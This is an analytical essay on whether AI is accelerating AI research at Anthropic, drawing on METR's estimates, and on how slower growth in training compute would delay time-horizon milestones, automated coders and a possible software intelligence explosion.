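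Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

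The answer depends heavily on how much extra code helps research. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. If it rises with the cube root, output only doubles. If half of the new code is padding, the increase drops to 2 times with the square root and 1.6 times with the cube root.

More research output also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor. If λ is 0.5 in the idea production function, researchers would have to do four times as much work to double the pace. Returns to AI labour may diminish especially quickly if researchers can write code for many more experiments than they have the chips to run.

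### Anthropic's own finding and METR's

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but denied that its pace had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the confidential version implied a factor of 1.97.

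METR made this calculation during an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, where its staff also reviewed other internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several of the underlying estimates. Most of the estimates below use Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

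| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, with fewer new models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because Anthropic's models may have trailed the frontier in 2025. If they did, part of Anthropic's later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. METR's other explanation is that earlier models from other companies were better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

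METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

However, outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also saw several plausible ways to interpret much of that evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

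The dates also limit how much of the speed-up AI labour can explain. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but Claude still led only 1% of the work in March 2026. It was already assisting with much of the rest, which could have sped up research somewhat. METR therefore thinks that other causes contributed in late 2025 and that AI contributed more over time.

Anthropic's denial in August may therefore have been out of date within months, or already wrong when it appeared. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration at the time. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much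 to research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, and the evidence makes a doubling likely but does not establish that it will last.

The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, when he asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading and METR's estimate are compatible, because they concern different companies and different kinds of work. A model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while remaining poor at choosing which experiments to run. But if faster benchmark gains were carrying over strongly to research everywhere, OpenAI's results on research tasks should eventually improve too.

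### What the data can separate

AI labour is unlikely to have caused the 2024 bend, because AI systems still mostly played an assisting role in Anthropic's research in August 2025. Growth in total training compute alone cannot explain the faster pace either, because a developer can make a better model with less of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Higher returns are much harder to separate from the growth of reinforcement learning and thinking time, because all three changed within the same few months. A regression on public scores has trouble telling their effects apart, just as it has trouble separating experience from time when production grows steadily. Developers could separate them by training copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing each copy with different limits on thinking time.

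It is unclear whether progress at Anthropic jumped once or is continuing at a faster pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, followed by progress at the earlier pace, but that the newer internal models point to a faster pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Globaia cites other commentators who think a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration does.

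Another year of scores would help to settle this. If the past year's 29 points included a one-time jump, the next year's gain would fall back to about 15 points. If the pace has changed for good, the gain would stay at about 29. The index could show a difference that large if the benchmarks stay hard enough and Anthropic keeps reporting the scores of its unreleased models.

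## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If training compute stopped growing fivefold a year, AI would probably improve more slowly, much as solar modules get cheaper more slowly when production growth slows. The size of the effect depends mainly on where better algorithms come from. If researchers need ever more compute to find them, algorithmic progress would slow too, but if AI systems can find them with the chips that already exist, progress could continue or even speed up.

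### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They start from

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs only half as much compute for the same result. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_Y = γ·(g_C + g_A)

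where each g is a growth rate and γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in A·C.

Algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with experimental compute E as the research effort. In a steady state, g_A is therefore (λ/β)·g_E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the result is

g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Time horizons and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Time horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

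The table illustrates this using their estimates of 0.454 for γ and 3.5-fold yearly growth for algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that training compute was growing fourfold a year. Halving the logarithmic growth rate turns fourfold growth into twofold growth.

| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
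| Only training compute slows | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 9 months |
| Algorithms slow too | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 14 months |

On its own, slower growth in training compute reduces time horizon growth by only about a quarter. The rest of the effect comes from slower algorithmic progress, so the total depends heavily on whether compute drives that progress.

### A test on two model families

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

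A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, but the trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error. This raised the R² to 0.95.

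They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remained. A straight line can also easily get a high R² when both variables rise together over four orders of magnitude, even if the true relationship is a gentle curve. A curve fit slightly better, and under it a slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two years under a straight line.

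The test has no bearing on whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, because the algorithms were the same within each family.

### The projection to 2033

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, and found that the two had grown at nearly the same rate. They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

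As a result, AI systems can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is further from a month, so more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown. Suppose a slowdown lengthens the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 21. A milestone two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 28 months late, while one five doublings away arrives almost six years late.

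The 2033 date already looks too late. By April 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was roughly 17 hours, 3.3 doublings short of a working month of about 167 hours. AI systems would reach a working month in mid-2027 if the horizon doubled every 129 days, and in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months. Both dates fall before most of the projected slowdown. The 17-hour estimate is uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would move either date by only one doubling, which is about four months at the faster rate and seven at the slower.

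Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching speedup in training compute, which also weakens the theory. Suppose time horizon growth has risen from 1.20 a year to 1.96, which is one doubling every 129 days. If all of that growth depends on compute, halving compute growth would lengthen each doubling to about eight and a half months. If the extra 0.76 comes from something that doesn't need more compute, the same slowdown would lengthen each doubling to only about six months.

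Compute plans have grown too. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, so the projected slowdown has not started yet. But a larger budget that grows no faster brings only a one-time gain. If OpenAI had twice its planned compute in every future year, time horizons would eventually be about twice as long, a gain equal to about seven months of progress at the old pace.

### Adding researchers to the model

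Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly because this makes the mathematics simpler. In an appendix they add human researchers:

g_A = (λ/β)·((1 − α)·g_E + α·g_L)

Here g_L is the growth rate of research labour and α is the weight on research labour. The paper uses 0.67 for α, 0.95 for λ/β, and 1.6-fold a year for the growth of OpenAI's staff. With these values, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

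The reduction is smaller if labour grows faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts staff growth at leading AI companies at about 2.4-fold a year. With that rate and fourfold compute growth, the same formula gives a reduction of 38%. If AI systems increased total research labour tenfold a year, the reduction would be 28%. But a company that can't afford more chips may also hire fewer people. If hiring growth halves along with compute growth, the reduction is 50% again.

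AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If total compute stops growing, running more of these systems will leave fewer chips for experiments.

The assumption that training and experimental compute grow together may also fail for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. Without any new chips, raising that share to 50% would make the largest run five times as big, which is a year's growth on the recent trend. But it would cut the compute for experiments by almost half, so algorithms might improve more slowly afterwards.

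The proportional rule also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If some improvements help only in large training runs, a slowdown in compute slows progress more than the rule implies. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute (C) multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency (A) and C. If C stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms don't raise capability until the developer gets more compute.

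### Whether scarce compute would stop software from improving itself

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any more hardware. Whether one is possible depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

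where R is the pace of research, K is compute, L is human and AI labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, R has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour the company adds. The table shows the pace of research with today's compute, before allowing for the fact that ideas get harder to find.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
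|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI cite an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. That value would cap progress at six times the current pace, so a software explosion would soon end. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Manufacturing studies typically cover changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also plan experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and rely more on small ones. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments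 on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. Forethought counters that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against a hard limit at today's scale, but the number of researchers was also rising, which may have hidden a weaker limit.

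Forethought expects scarce compute to matter only in the late stages of an explosion. This seems somewhat optimistic, because the table shows that with 1,000 times the labour, research is already only a third as fast at a ρ of −0.2 as at a ρ of 0. Forethought's own estimate is a cautious 10–40% chance that effective training compute (A·C) could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

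In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute compute for labour. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

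Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes (a ρ of 0.61). But when they assumed that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity dropped to about zero, which would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

The data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. When they added training compute to the regression, they had essentially the same series on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depended only on changes in staff numbers. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since later estimates for OpenAI put experiments at about nine times the compute of final training runs.

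Tadepalli separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. A software explosion requires rapid improvement in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do slow research down, and if only capability improves, an AI company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

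Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency would each double for every doubling of research effort. Both figures must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the main objection, which is that compute for training and experiments could run short.

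Including experimental compute could easily push the estimate for efficiency below the threshold. The 1.07 comes from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86. If experimental compute makes up half of research effort and grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, research effort grows at 1.03 a year and the estimate falls to 0.90.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better model speeds up research. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per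 point is increasing.

At 9% per point, the feedback loop has a strength of about 0.56. It would have to be stronger than 1 for progress to speed up while outside inputs stood still. At 0.56, the loop multiplies the effect of those inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, but progress still depends on them. If the growth of both chips and human staff halved, algorithmic progress would eventually halve too, even with AI systems doing much of the research.

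### Why compute growth may slow

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because each round of investment involves bigger construction projects and so takes longer than the last. Investors are unlikely to increase spending a thousandfold at once. They are more likely to increase it tenfold, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide whether to continue.

| Compute investment by one developer | Main constraint | Lead time |
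|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035 instead, assuming that each tenfold increase requires an extra year of lead time. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so most of the five-year delay comes from Epoch AI's assumption that delays accumulate. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI puts the extra lead time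 at eight months and considers four months plausible.

Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors have not always waited for results either. Lenders assembled much of the money for Anthropic's data centres before its revenue rose sharply. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. This counts against an early slowdown but not a later one, because OpenAI has yet to reach the scale at which it would need new chip factories.

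*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) focuses on the cost of training systems. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Between the two, computing power grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, and costs grew 2.35-fold a year. If costs kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI became a much bigger commercial success.

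Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050, or about 2046 if budgets still grew by 10% a year. With flat budgets, a time horizon that now doubles every 129 days would double only every 16 months under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule.

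Even 1.4-fold growth may be optimistic if chips follow Wright's law. Suppose half of the current fall in the price of computation, 0.40 a year, comes from experience that triples every year, which implies an experience exponent of 0.18, and the other half is an exogenous trend. If total spending on AI chips stopped growing, sales would grow only as fast as prices fell, and the decline would settle at 0.20/(1 − 0.18), or 0.24 a year. Computation would then get cheaper by a factor of 1.28 a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 31 years instead of 22.

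Nesov also expected developers to run short of text. He estimated that a model trained efficiently with the 2026 system could use 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets contained 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating the data about five times would supply only half of what the model could use. Reinforcement learning can use compute without more text, but in 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that it kept working at much larger scale. Reasoning models have kept improving since then, which makes this less of a concern.

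Nesov's condition of commercial success also looks closer to being met. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer seems far-fetched. A $770 billion system would still cost more than seven years of that revenue. At the current price of about $38 billion per gigawatt, it would need about 20 gigawatts of power, as much as 20 million American homes use.

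The largest technology companies plan to keep spending more for at least another year. But if their capital spending kept growing by 70% a year from nearly $700 billion in 2026, it would reach about $5.8 trillion in 2030, more than Japan's yearly output. Spending growth must slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Local opposition is a smaller obstacle so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about an eighth of what the largest companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

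### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it starts. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues use to forecast AI progress, includes both compute and labour. With Kokotajlo's settings, its forecast for an automated coder, an AI system that could take over all of an AI company's coding, is 2030. One of the developers reran the model with training and experimental compute frozen from the start of 2027, so that AI companies kept their existing chips but added no more. The forecast moved to 2039, which means the remaining progress took about 12 years instead of three.

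The fourfold delay follows from a rough calculation. Growth in training compute accounts for about half of progress, and freezing compute removes that half almost immediately. The other half comes from better algorithms, which slow down gradually because researchers can still use the existing chips. Over the 12 years, algorithms improve at about half their old pace on average, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its original pace.

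When the developer froze compute at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late, because companies had many more chips by then and AI systems were already close to the milestone. But the later freeze still slowed the step from an automated coder to superintelligence, which took four years, compared with 1.3 years without a freeze and more than five with the 2027 freeze.

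These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well labour can replace compute. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, while unlimited coding labour raises it at most 15-fold. That 15-fold limit corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26 in the formula for labour and compute, between the manufacturing estimate and Forethought's range.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives a similar long-run result once it includes researchers. If compute stops growing but staff numbers continue to rise 1.6- to 2.4-fold a year, time horizons eventually grow at 14 to 23% of their old rate. In the AI Futures Model, research effort keeps growing at about 30% of its old rate after compute stops growing. Since algorithms account for about half of progress, overall progress eventually slows to about 15% of its old pace. The agreement is only modest evidence, because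 both calculations rely on the same kind of idea production function and neither includes a self-sustaining feedback loop.
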